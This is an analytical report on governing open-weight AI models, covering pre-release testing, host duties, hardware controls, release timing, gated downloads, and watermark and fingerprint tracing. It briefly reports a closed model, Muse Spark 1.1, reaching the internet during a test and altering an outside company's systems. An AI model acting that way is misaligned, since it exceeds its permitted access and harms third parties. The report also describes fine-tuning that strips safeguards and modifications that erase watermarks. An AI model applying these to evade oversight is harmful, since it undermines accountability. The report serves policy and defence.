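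The post leaves open what should happen to an open-weight model that fails. If its developer could not publish it, Amodei's policy would keep some models hosted, as Toh and Jain want, but only after testing each one. The policy's effect would also depend on how a regulator treated inconclusive results. According to Zhang, Anthropic itself could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Counting inconclusive results as failures would allow few leading models to have open weights, while counting them as passes would let some dangerous models through.

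Anthropic sells only closed models. Amodei acknowledges that a ban on open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this was never his goal. Sacks is among those who accuse the company of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Mandatory testing could also favour Anthropic, though less than a ban would. An open model would presumably have to pass with its safeguards removed, since users can remove them, while a hosted model could pass with its safeguards in place.

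### Duties for hosts, clouds and download sites

Governments could instead regulate the companies that distribute or run the weights. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US government should test capable models, both open and closed, and ban those that fail. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered an outside company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from the testing that version 1.1 needed.

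Opponents of a ban say it would be pointless because weights spread worldwide within minutes of publication. MacCarthy replies that most people would still have to download a banned model from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and that both are subject to American law. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments consider worthwhile even though some people break them. A ban would push a dangerous model out of ordinary use, but it would not reach foreign servers. He relies on cooperation with China to deal with those, and he thinks the United States would have more leverage if every model had to meet its safety rules before entering the American market. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also proposes this requirement.

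The size of the largest models strengthens this argument. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any laptop. Most people who want to use K3 therefore need a host or rented machines. The argument is weaker for small models, which run on ordinary computers.

Stout, writing for the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, also wants to regulate companies that provide access, but he opposes bans on weights. He calls these companies the "least-cost avoiders", a legal term for whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. A company that runs a model can see how customers create accounts, how they pay and what patterns appear in their requests. Stout also argues that rules for services are more likely to survive in court. An Entity List designation does not stop an American from downloading a public file, and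 the main US sanctions statute's exemption for informational materials could protect free model weights.

His own example of misuse shows how difficult the work would be. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They got that far even though Anthropic had account records and a strong commercial reason to stop them. A host running someone else's open-weight model would have less reason to look for such accounts, since anyone can download the model.

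MacCarthy would have hosts refuse to run a dangerous model for anybody, whereas Stout would let them run it while monitoring their customers, which is closer to the identification and monitoring that hosted services already practise. Gomes proposes liability as another incentive. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that supply software commercially can owe compensation for defects even if they were not at fault. This could cover a host or a seller of modified models, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

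Hosts and cloud companies would bear the direct costs, and many of them signed the July letter. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could spread the cost of compliance over far more customers than a small host can. A duty on hosts can also become a ban in practice. Under the 2025 White House proposal, for example, a company that had to guarantee the security of a Chinese model and pay for any breach might stop offering it.

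### Controls built into weights or hardware

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that models can be both open and controlled. He would govern the machines that run the weights and let the weights circulate.

He argues that restrictions alone shift AI use to channels that nobody can oversee, such as foreign providers, smuggled chips and tools that employees use without permission. Restrictions would also harm countries that cannot train their own models. A study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics processors that AI needs. A public hospital elsewhere can send its patients' data to a foreign service or run a small open-weight model on its own servers. If open weights were restricted, it would have only the foreign service.

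Gomes builds on a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure on AI chips. The chip could then provide signed proof of certain facts about its work, such as the amount of computing in a training run, without revealing the data. He suggests beginning with three rules:

1. Chips record every training run above a set amount of computing.
2. The most capable models run only on verified installations, which prevents unauthorised copying.
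3. Chips report periodically to a licensing authority, and lose some of their capabilities if they fail to do so.

The log under the first rule would show which hardware had carried out a large training run, but not who later used the model or what they asked it. It would also miss the small amount of fine-tuning needed to remove a model's safeguards, as would SB 1047's threshold for modified models.

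The second rule goes further and conflicts with his promise of open access. If the most capable models could run only on verified installations, people could no longer copy them freely and run them wherever they like, so those models would not be open-weight in the usual sense. For these models, which are the ones in dispute, Gomes's position would be close to Toh and Jain's. The two positions would still differ over who operates the machine, since a verified installation could belong to a hospital or a government instead of the developer.

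Existing chips are another gap, since Gomes concedes that data centres will keep using them for years. He compares the transition to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. A government that could use chip controls to disable dangerous computing could also use them for political ends, such as disabling a newspaper's or a competitor's computers. Gomes would require authorisation from several independent parties for any shutdown, a log of every action that is open to independent auditors, and an expiry date for the powers.

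Controls built into the weights would not need new chips. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. But making the weights safer, like filtering the training data, would not by itself identify users or cut off their access.

The hardware plan requires chip-makers' cooperation, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Gomes expects manufacturers to take part if governments offer them wider export markets. Countries without leading AI developers also have an interest in the plan, because it would preserve their access to weights made elsewhere.

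### Stronger defences instead of controls on open models

The signatories of the July letter acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", which is the basis of Toh and Jain's case. But the signatories argue that restricting open models would make society less safe.

The signatories say open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if most of the economy relies on a few of them, one failure can do widespread damage. With open models, many independent teams can look for flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories ask governments to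 fund computing power and shared evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

Their security argument is that cyberattackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and repair weaknesses first. Stout adds that billions of devices need protection and that few of their owners will pay $200 a month for a leading closed model. Local open models could check emails for fraud or review a small company's security logs at much lower cost.

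Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. Zhang raises a similar doubt about cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender has to guard against every possible one. He cites early polling of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. The signatories offer no plan for biological defence, so their case is much stronger for software, which a company can sometimes repair within hours.

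Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Better defences can help find and remove these images, but they cannot undo the harm already done to the children shown in them.

The signatories reject prohibition and do not discuss whether anyone should identify or monitor users. They also support rigorous evaluation, so a company could sign the letter and still accept the tests Amodei wants, which may explain how OpenAI could join. Commercial interests may also have played a part. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft sells closed models and hosts open ones. The Week's *AI* describes a separate letter to officials from some 200 small companies, which want cheap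 models. Moonshot was short of computing capacity, and publishing K3's weights would let other companies serve the customers it was turning away.

### Marginal risk

Those who oppose special duties for open models often propose judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way of assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. A developer worried that criminals will use its new model to write fraudulent emails would:

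1. specify who the criminals are and how they would use the model;
2. estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models;
3. examine existing defences, such as spam filters and bank checks;
4. look for evidence that publishing the weights would make the fraud worse;
5. consider how difficult it would be to defend against the increase;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties in the assessment.

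If criminals can already write convincing emails with an older downloaded model, withholding the new one does little to stop them. Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low in some cases, but that there was too little research to judge it in others, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that earlier studies disagreed partly because each covered only some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk and made different assumptions. Their review dates from early 2024, when open models were far weaker, so it cannot show that the marginal risk of a model like K3 is low.

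OpenAI used the same idea before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company's researchers gave extra weight to what the model would add to existing technology because OpenAI would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. They compared it with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and other models. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biological knowledge, and the leading open models of the time did about as well. The researchers concluded that releasing the model could still add some biological capability.

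How much risk an open model adds depends on which models are already available. If the only comparable model is hosted, an attacker must get past its classifiers and keep an account open to use it. Publishing the weights of an equally capable model removes those obstacles, so it can add considerable risk without adding new capability.

The baseline also rises with each release. Suppose ten releases in a row each increase an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous task by one percentage point, and a regulator allows any increase below two points. Every release passes, and the amateur's chance rises by ten points in total. To prevent this, the regulator could measure each model against the baseline on a fixed date or set an absolute limit. But if comparable weights were already available, an absolute limit would forbid releases that added little risk.

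### What waiting before release is worth

A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are out. It therefore has a reason to wait whenever it might learn something that would change its decision. But while it waits, people who need to modify the model or keep their data private have to do without it.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose society loses 2 units of benefit for each month a model is hosted before its weights are released, or 6 units over three months. There is a 2% chance that the model has an undetected danger that would cause 1,000 units of harm once the weights were public, so the expected harm is 20 units. If the developer has a 50% chance of finding the danger during those three months, and would then withhold the weights, waiting prevents 10 units of harm on average. This exceeds the 6 units of lost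 benefit, so waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose a rival is about to publish an equivalent, equally dangerous model, so that half the loss will happen whatever the developer does. Waiting then saves only 5 units and still gives up 6, so it is no longer worthwhile. In this example, the three-month wait is justified only if the developer can still prevent more than 60% of the loss.

A shorter wait may still make sense. If one month of hosting gives a 25% chance of finding the danger, the results are as follows:

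| Time hosted before release | Cost of waiting | Expected saving, no rival release | Expected saving, half the loss unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| One month | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

A developer could dispute every input, especially the 2%, since there is no record of past catastrophes to estimate it from. The chance of finding the danger depends on how people use the hosted version. If users cannot fine-tune it, the developer may learn little about what the model can do without its safeguards.

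A rival's release helps some groups more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, from defenders with few resources and from opportunists who use whatever is easy to get. A state agency can steal weights or distil a hosted model, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software usually cannot. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding a model delays the defenders more.

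In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, and defenders take 1.43. He assumes that a group's chance of finding one is constant over time, so the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt), where λ is 1 divided by the average wait. After one year, this is about 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, immediate release would therefore help defenders more, on average, at that point. But opportunists who would never have found a substitute would gain the model's full capability.

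Developers can also use the waiting period to give selected defenders early access. The defenders get an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the defenders need three months on average, also with a constant chance of finishing, and the weights become public after three months. At Commey's baseline rate for attackers, the defenders have about a 57% chance of finishing in time.

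Commey assumes his rates rather than measuring them. Depending on the rates assumed, the best option can be controlled access, early access for defenders, or open release with or without default safeguards. His model shows what a regulator would have to measure. The argument that a rival will publish an AI model anyway supports releasing it only if the people most likely to misuse it could and would use the rival's version.

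### The factual questions that divide the positions

People who agreed on how to value safety, privacy and competition could still disagree about open-weight models, because they could give different answers to these questions:

- **Can anyone identify the people who download a model, or trace what they do with it?** If so, gated downloads could offer some accountability without keeping the weights on a server.
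- **Can chips or weights enforce revocation against a determined owner of the machine?** Gomes's plan depends on this, and on how quickly new chips replace those already in use.
- **How many harmful users rely on hosts or well-known download sites?** Duties on those companies achieve little if serious attackers run their own copies, but they could achieve a lot if most misuse is casual.
- **How soon can attackers and defenders find equivalents elsewhere?** The longer attackers would have to wait, the more a delayed release is worth.
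- **Does wide access help defenders more than attackers?** The answer may be yes for software and no for biology.
- **How much danger do tests before release miss?** Amodei's proposal requires tests that can tell dangerous models from harmless ones, including after users have modified them.
- **What would identification, monitoring and revocation cost open-source developers?** High costs could end projects that pose little risk or drive them abroad.
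- **Would controls leave a few companies or governments in charge of advanced AI?** The letter's signatories expect closed models to have this effect, and Gomes fears that chip controls could have it too unless several parties share the power to use them.

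## Whether people who download a model can be identified and their use traced

A developer can learn who downloads its model by requiring people to identify themselves first. But it still won't know who later runs the model or for what purpose, since anyone who has the files can share them. Watermarks and fingerprints may help trace some of this use by showing which model produced a text, or which model a company has modified and renamed.

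### Licences, identity checks and temporary gates

The least restrictive way to control downloads is a click-through licence. On Hugging Face, a developer can make users log in, accept its terms and share a username and email address before the download starts. This gives the developer a list of accounts, but anyone can open an email account under a false name. The terms are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. People who modify a model and upload the result also often drop the original's restrictions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and the social enterprise Concordia AI, lists this problem among the limits of oversight by download sites.

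A stricter identity check requires a passport or proof of employment. It gives investigators a real name, but it takes applicants' time, reduces their privacy, and excludes people who lack the right documents. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that know-your-customer checks would destroy the core of open access, and that people could evade them through theft or intermediaries. The same article proposes restricting the riskiest models, such as those that can design biological weapons, to vetted researchers. People could try to evade that restriction in the same ways, but a developer can monitor a few hundred researchers far more closely than millions of ordinary users.

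Some developers restrict access to a model only until they publish its weights. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in 2026, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings and then opened hosted access more widely. Once the weights are public, however, no one can tell from a list of early partners who has them.

### What vetting achieved for biomedical data

Medical researchers have for years been vetted before downloading some kinds of data. To get data from dbGaP, a database of genetic and health data run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), outside researchers must register an account and apply for each dataset. An official at the researcher's institution must approve the request, and then an NIH committee reviews it. According to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, the committee may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear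 or if the research might harm a group, for example by stigmatising it. Once approved, the researcher can download the files. Under the NIH data use agreement, access lasts one year, after which the researcher must renew it or close the project.

By July 2018 NIH had approved 42,292 requests for data and identified 38 violations, or about 0.1%, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. The violations included mistakes by the researchers who had submitted the data and cases where users published their findings before an agreed date, so not all of them were leaks. Some leaks could also be missing from the count, because NIH relies partly on users to report their own violations.

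In one of the 38 cases, NIH used its list of recipients to recall a dataset that included information about a participant who had withdrawn from the study. It asked the 49 approved users who had downloaded the dataset to destroy their copies and any resulting analyses, and confirmed that they had done so, according to NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018). A developer with a gated model could make the same request after finding a dangerous flaw. Universities would probably comply because they would want to receive the next model, but anybody who had applied in bad faith probably would not.

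UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, ran into the limits of this approach in April 2026, when the data appeared for sale on a Chinese consumer website owned by Alibaba. Its chief executive, Collins, explained in *A message to our participants* that the charity had supplied the data to researchers at three academic institutions. The researchers had passed a review, and their institutions had signed contracts to keep the data secure. Alibaba removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data. A British minister told Parliament that there had been "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", according to Financial Express's *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. Until late 2024, approved researchers could download Biobank data directly to their own systems.

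Vetting allowed UK Biobank to name the institutions and suspend them, along with the individuals involved. But the charity did not think better vetting would be enough. It closed its research platform to everyone, which shut out more than 20,000 researchers. It also limited the size of the files researchers could export and began developing an automated check on exports. When UK Biobank was preparing to reopen in November, some researchers remained barred because they had not deleted participant data from private code repositories, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. The charity also plans stricter checks on the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and institutions, as Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports.

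Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the case to argue that oversight has to continue after an institution grants access. UK Biobank can continue its oversight because researchers can work on its platform and take away only their results. A developer that copied this arrangement would keep the weights on its own servers and let users take away only the model's answers, which would make the model hosted rather than open-weight.

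### The LLaMA leak and the arithmetic of gates

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a language model with versions of up to 65 billion parameters, and invited researchers at universities, public bodies and companies to apply for the weights. It considered applications case by case and prohibited commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the files through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. Since no single site held the files, Meta could not remove them with one request. It sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies and continued to accept applications, but people could now get the weights without applying. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

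A single recipient can defeat a gate, so the number of recipients matters as much as their average honesty. If each of *n* recipients leaks the weights with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that nobody leaks them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose *p* is 0.5%, so that 199 recipients in 200 keep the files safe:

| Recipients | Chance of at least one leak |
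|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

To keep the risk below 10% with 1,000 recipients, a developer would need *p* to be about 0.01%, or one leak per 9,500 recipients. This rate includes accidents and thefts as well as deliberate leaks.

Nobody has a good estimate of *p* for AI models. If *p* equaled NIH's violation rate of 0.09% per request, a gate with 1,000 recipients would still fail 59% of the time. The rate of leaks from dbGaP may be lower, since the 38 violations include other mistakes. But people are also more tempted to share a popular model than a stranger's genetic data, and many would think it harmless or even admirable. Recipients are also not fully independent. A hundred researchers at one careless university may behave more like a single recipient with a high chance of leaking.

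Restricting downloads to approved recipients works better with a small group, but even with a large one it can delay a leak. If the chance of a leak is 0.5% per recipient per year, the average wait for the first leak is about two years with 100 recipients and ten weeks with 1,000. Ten weeks might be enough for selected defenders to repair some software. A leaked file may also be hard to find at first, which would keep some casual users away for longer. A government that wanted to control a model permanently would need a much smaller group than most open-source projects could accept.

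### Proving eligibility without giving a name

Gated downloads create a register of everyone who requested a particular model. A government might use it to find dissidents, or a thief to find organisations with weights worth stealing. Anonymous credentials reduce this danger by letting a user prove that a trusted body has vetted her without revealing who she is.

The cryptographer David Chaum described one way to do this, the blind signature, in the early 1980s. Suppose a university checks Maria's passport and qualifications. Her computer then chooses a random serial number *m* and disguises it by multiplying it by *r*^*e*, where *r* is another random number and *e* is part of the university's public key. The university signs the disguised number by raising it to a secret power *d*. The keys are designed so that this turns *r*^*e* back into *r*, so the result is *m*^*d* × *r*. (All the arithmetic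 uses remainders after division by a large public number.) Maria's computer divides by *r* to get *m*^*d*, the university's signature on a serial number the university has never seen.

Maria sends *m* and the signature to the download site. The site checks them against the university's public key and records the serial number so that nobody can use it twice. The site's operator can tell that a vetted person is downloading the model, but not which one. The university knows it vetted Maria, but it can't identify her download even if it compares records with the site. In practice, her anonymity also depends on enough other people using credentials. If the university issued only two that month, or if she connects from her office, her internet address and the timing of the download may identify her.

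More elaborate credentials let users prove that they are not on a list of barred people, again without giving their names, so the university could stop Maria from downloading more models. It could not affect the copy she already has, because the weights run without checking any credential. A friend she gives the files to would not need one either. Maria could also lend her credential before using it, unless the system ties it to something she would not hand over, such as her phone.

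Anonymity also makes leaks harder to punish, which might increase *p*. Some designs let a court or a group of trustees uncover the name behind a download if enough of them agree. The developer then holds no register of names, but the people who can uncover them could together reconstruct one, so its safety depends on those people.

### How a watermark test works

A developer that does not know who has its model may still want to recognise the model's output. A language model generates text one token at a time, and there are usually several reasonable choices for the next token. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary at each step into a favoured list and the rest. The software then slightly raises the probability of each favoured token. Readers do not notice the change, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count how many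 favoured tokens the text contains.

Suppose the favoured list always contains 25% of the vocabulary. In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 50 should be on it by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count normally strays from 50, is √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector finds 90 favoured tokens, the excess of 40 is about 6.5 standard deviations:

*z* = (90 − 50) / 6.12 ≈ 6.5

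Ordinary text would produce such a count less than once in a billion tries. Short texts give much weaker evidence. The same proportion in a 20-token text, nine favoured tokens, would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

Modifying the model can weaken the watermark without removing it. If the share of favoured tokens falls from 45% to 34%, a 200-token text reaches a *z* of only 2.9, and it takes about 1,000 tokens to get back to 6.5. Detection might therefore still work for a long report but not for a phishing email.

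Researchers often measure how many watermarked texts a detector catches when it is set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary ones. That error rate is convenient for comparing methods but too high for accusing people. Suppose a school checks 100,000 essays, of which 1,000 came from a watermarked model, and the detector catches 90% of those. It correctly flags 900 essays and wrongly flags 990 others, so an accused pupil is more likely to be innocent than guilty. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer pupils but miss more essays with weak watermarks.

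A hosted service can apply this watermark to everything its model writes. The software that chooses each token makes the adjustment, which is not part of the weights. Someone who downloads the model also chooses that software, and standard programs for running models do not include the developer's secret adjustment, so the output has no watermark even if the user never tries to remove it. Casper and colleagues therefore treat such watermarks as ones that users can disable, and look to methods that change the weights themselves.

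### Watermarks trained into the weights

Developers can put a watermark into a model's weights by training the model on text from a watermarked version of itself. The model learns to prefer the tokens the watermark favours, and it keeps this preference whatever software the user runs. Other methods add a faint pattern of noise directly to the weights. Both kinds of watermark have to survive the changes people normally make to open-weight models.

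Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, surveyed the research literature and popular models on Hugging Face to find out what that involves. They identified four main kinds of modification:

- quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory;
- pruning, which removes some of the weights;
- merging, which combines the weights of several models;
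- fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues cite this research as evidence that all four modifications can make existing watermarks undetectable. A watermark can therefore be lost without anyone trying to remove it, for example when a hobbyist quantizes a model to fit it on a small graphics card.

Two studies from the summer of 2026 report some progress. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests watermarks in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. To simulate an adversary, the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text for up to 2,500 steps (about 60 million tokens) and measured detection every 500 steps. They also quantized the model and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. The paper notes that after instruction training, a watermark can remain strong in general text but weaken in answers to instructions. This is a serious limitation because most people use language models by giving them instructions.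 A detector that scores well on continuations of news articles may do much worse on emails and code the model writes on request.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents a new watermark for models that people fine-tune and then merge with others. It held up better after merging than an earlier trained-in watermark, although before merging the two were about equally easy to detect and affected text quality about equally. Merging also restored some of the new watermark's signal that fine-tuning had removed, which did not consistently happen with the earlier method. The researchers also tested several merges in succession, as hobbyists often do.

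These results make it more plausible that a watermark could survive ordinary use, but they are weaker evidence that it could survive a determined opponent. Sixty million tokens is tiny compared with the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2, and an opponent with more money could train for much longer. Casper and colleagues add that researchers lack a standard benchmark for realistic combinations of changes, such as quantization followed by fine-tuning, and that even robust watermarks are vulnerable to distillation.

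Even a permanent watermark helps only if someone other than the user sees the text. A platform could use watermarks to recognise thousands of propaganda posts, but they would not reveal that a person had asked a model on a private computer how to grow a pathogen, because that person might never share the answer. Watermarks therefore address fraud and disinformation much better than the biological risks that worry Amodei.

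### Fingerprints and families of models

A fingerprint identifies a model rather than the text it generates. Suppose a company advertises a new model as its own, but a developer suspects it is a fine-tuned copy of an open one. With the weights of both models, the developer can compare them directly. If the company offers only a hosted service, the developer has to compare their behavior.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes LLMPrint, a behavioural test for whether one model is derived from another. It searches for unusual prompts that make the original model consistently prefer one token over another. A derivative should share many of these preferences, and an unrelated model should not. The evaluation covered five base models and about 700 suspect models, and used models known to be unrelated to set the level of agreement that counts as a match.

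That choice can decide the result. If a suspect model agrees with the original on 80 of 100 such prompts, and unrelated models agree half the time, 80 is six standard deviations above the expected number. But models from different developers often have similar designs and training data. If that makes them agree 70% of the time, 80 is only 2.2 standard deviations above the expected number, which would be weak evidence in a lawsuit.

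A fair test must therefore include unrelated models that look alike. *Stemma* (2026) does this with seven families of models from Hugging Face, three of which derive from Alibaba's Qwen and have similar designs and training but different origins. The models have 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. *Stemma* evaluates methods by how well they rank true relatives above unrelated models. A good ranking helps a researcher decide where to look first, but a court would also need to know how often a match above a fixed threshold is wrong.

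*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly criticises most existing methods for either setting their threshold by trial and error or choosing the most similar model from a list of candidates. The second approach always identifies a parent, even if the real one is not on the list. The paper instead proposes an analysis with formal statistical guarantees.

Fingerprints seem to survive modification better than watermarks, perhaps because they draw on features that run through the whole model. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by the internal pattern associated with refusing harmful requests. The method identified 76 derivatives with high accuracy, and the fingerprint remained recognisable after fine-tuning, quantization and merging. However, it was vulnerable to changes that break the model's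 safety training. The method would therefore easily recognise a model that a company has lightly adapted for customer service, but it might miss one altered to help criminals, the kind a regulator would most want to identify. Methods based on other features do not necessarily have this weakness.

### What public derivatives reveal

Many people publish their modified models openly, so researchers can learn a good deal about them without a hidden mark. Hugging Face pages often name the original model and show the uploader's account and the number of downloads. According to Casper and colleagues, developers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and many of these carry labels such as "uncensored". A regulator could track how soon such versions appear after a release and how popular they become. A developer could use the same information to decide whether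 to publish its next model.

When a model's page does not name the original, software can sometimes identify it from the weights, but doing this for a whole site is difficult. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Comparing each of them with 50 well-known base models would take 10 million tests. If only one test in 10,000 wrongly reported a match, there would be about 1,000 false matches. Casper and colleagues say that current methods have mostly not addressed merged models, which have several parents. These methods also cannot reliably trace models whose uploaders deliberately hide their origin.

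Public tracking also misses every derivative that its maker keeps private. A criminal group has no reason to publish its model unless it wants to sell it. A download count does not measure how many people use a model, since one company may download it repeatedly for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves a million customers.

Developers have reported little work on tracing open-weight models. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports of ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of techniques for tracing a model's origin or spread. The developers may have used such techniques without reporting them, but then outsiders could not rely on them or check how well they worked.

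### The model, the copy and the person

People who disagree about whether open-weight models are traceable often mean different things by "traceable". An investigator may want to know which model produced a text, which copy of that model produced it, or who was using that copy. Most of the research above is about identifying the model. If police learn that a phishing email came from gpt-oss-120b, they still don't know who generated it, because millions of people could have run that model.

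To identify whose copy has leaked, the developer must give each recipient slightly different weights. Ten binary digits are enough to number 1,000 recipients, since 2^10 is 1,024, although a real mark would repeat the digits many times in case some were lost. If the weights then appeared on a public site, the developer could read the number and look up who had received that copy. This mark is harder to preserve than an ordinary watermark, because a whole number has to survive the same modifications, not just one fact about the model's origin. Individual marks also complicate distribution. Users can currently confirm that a download is genuine by comparing it with a published checksum, and volunteers can share identical copies on other sites, but neither would work in the same way if each recipient's copy were different.

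Even an intact number identifies only the original recipient, who may have leaked the file or had it stolen from a badly secured university computer. If 10,000 people then download the file, their copies all have the same number, so it can help to find the source of the leak but cannot distinguish between later users.

To identify a person, an investigator needs a record linking them to a copy of the model or its use, such as an application form, a seized computer or a payment. If the person used a hosting service, it may also have an account record and logs. None of the techniques for marking text or weights creates such a record by itself.

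| Technique | Can it identify the model? | Can it identify the copy? | Can it identify the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download with identity checks | No | Only if each copy has its own mark | The original recipient, but not later users |
| Anonymous credential | No | No | No; it only proves that someone has passed a check |
| Watermark added by serving software | Yes, if the user leaves it on | No | No |
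| Watermark trained into the weights | Yes, while it survives modification | No | No |
| Fingerprint | Yes, often including derivatives | No | No |
| Individually marked weights | Yes, while the mark survives | Yes, until somebody shares the copy | The original recipient, if the developer kept a list |
| Tracking of public derivatives | Yes, if published | No | The uploader's account |

Checking recipients' identities and marking each recipient's copy of the weights offers the most accountability. A similar approach allowed UK Biobank to trace its data to three institutions. It can discourage recipients from leaking a model, because they would expect the developer to find out, but it helps little when anyone may download the model anonymously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that people can defeat marks and fingerprints with some effort, but argues that both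 make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

### Telemetry and privacy

Another possibility is telemetry, or software that sends data about its own use. Weights cannot do this by themselves, but the program that runs them could. At a minimum, it might notify the developer that someone had started a certain version of the model. A more intrusive program could send every prompt and answer, which would give the developer roughly the same information it gets from a hosted service.

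Even the minimal report would disclose the user's internet address and working hours. Full reports would defeat the purpose of running the model privately. A hospital, for example, might send its patients' records to the developer. The developer would also hold sensitive conversations that hackers could steal and courts could demand. Anonymous totals, such as the number of active installations, would harm privacy much less, but they would not identify anyone who misused the model.

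Users could remove the telemetry code or run the weights with a different program. Those with something to hide would have the strongest reason to do so, while a hospital that obeyed the rules would probably leave the code on. Compulsory telemetry would therefore reduce privacy most for the users who least need monitoring. Voluntary telemetry is easier to defend as a way to study how people use a model, provided researchers remember that the sample excludes anyone who opted out. Organisations could instead keep logs on their own machines and release them only under a court order. This would protect the data from the developer and help investigate an accident at a hospital, but criminals would not keep logs.

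### A test that would settle more of the dispute

Much of the disagreement about tracing concerns facts that researchers could test. They could give several hundred participants individually marked copies of a recent, capable open-weight model, then have separate teams modify the copies. Some teams would make the changes that ordinary users make, both singly and in sequence. Others would try to remove the marks within a fixed budget while keeping the model nearly as capable. The researchers would also add unrelated models with similar designs and training. Investigators who did not know the answers would then receive the kind of evidence they might have in a real case, such as a few emails or access to a hosted service. In each case, they would name the model, the copy and the recipient, or say that they could not tell.

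The organisers should count false accusations separately from missed identifications. To show with 95% confidence that a method falsely accuses fewer than one in 1,000 unrelated models, they would need to test about 3,000 unrelated models without a false accusation. LLMPrint was tested on about 700 suspect models, a large sample for this field. Even if all of them had been unrelated to the originals and the method had made no errors, the test would only have shown that the false accusation rate was below about 0.4%.

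Tests published so far suggest that the marks survive ordinary modifications but not deliberate attempts to remove them, though most of these tests used models much smaller than K3. Such marks would help researchers study how models spread and help developers enforce licences against companies that were not trying to hide. If the marks also survived deliberate removal, a developer could offer gated downloads with a credible threat of catching whoever leaked the weights.

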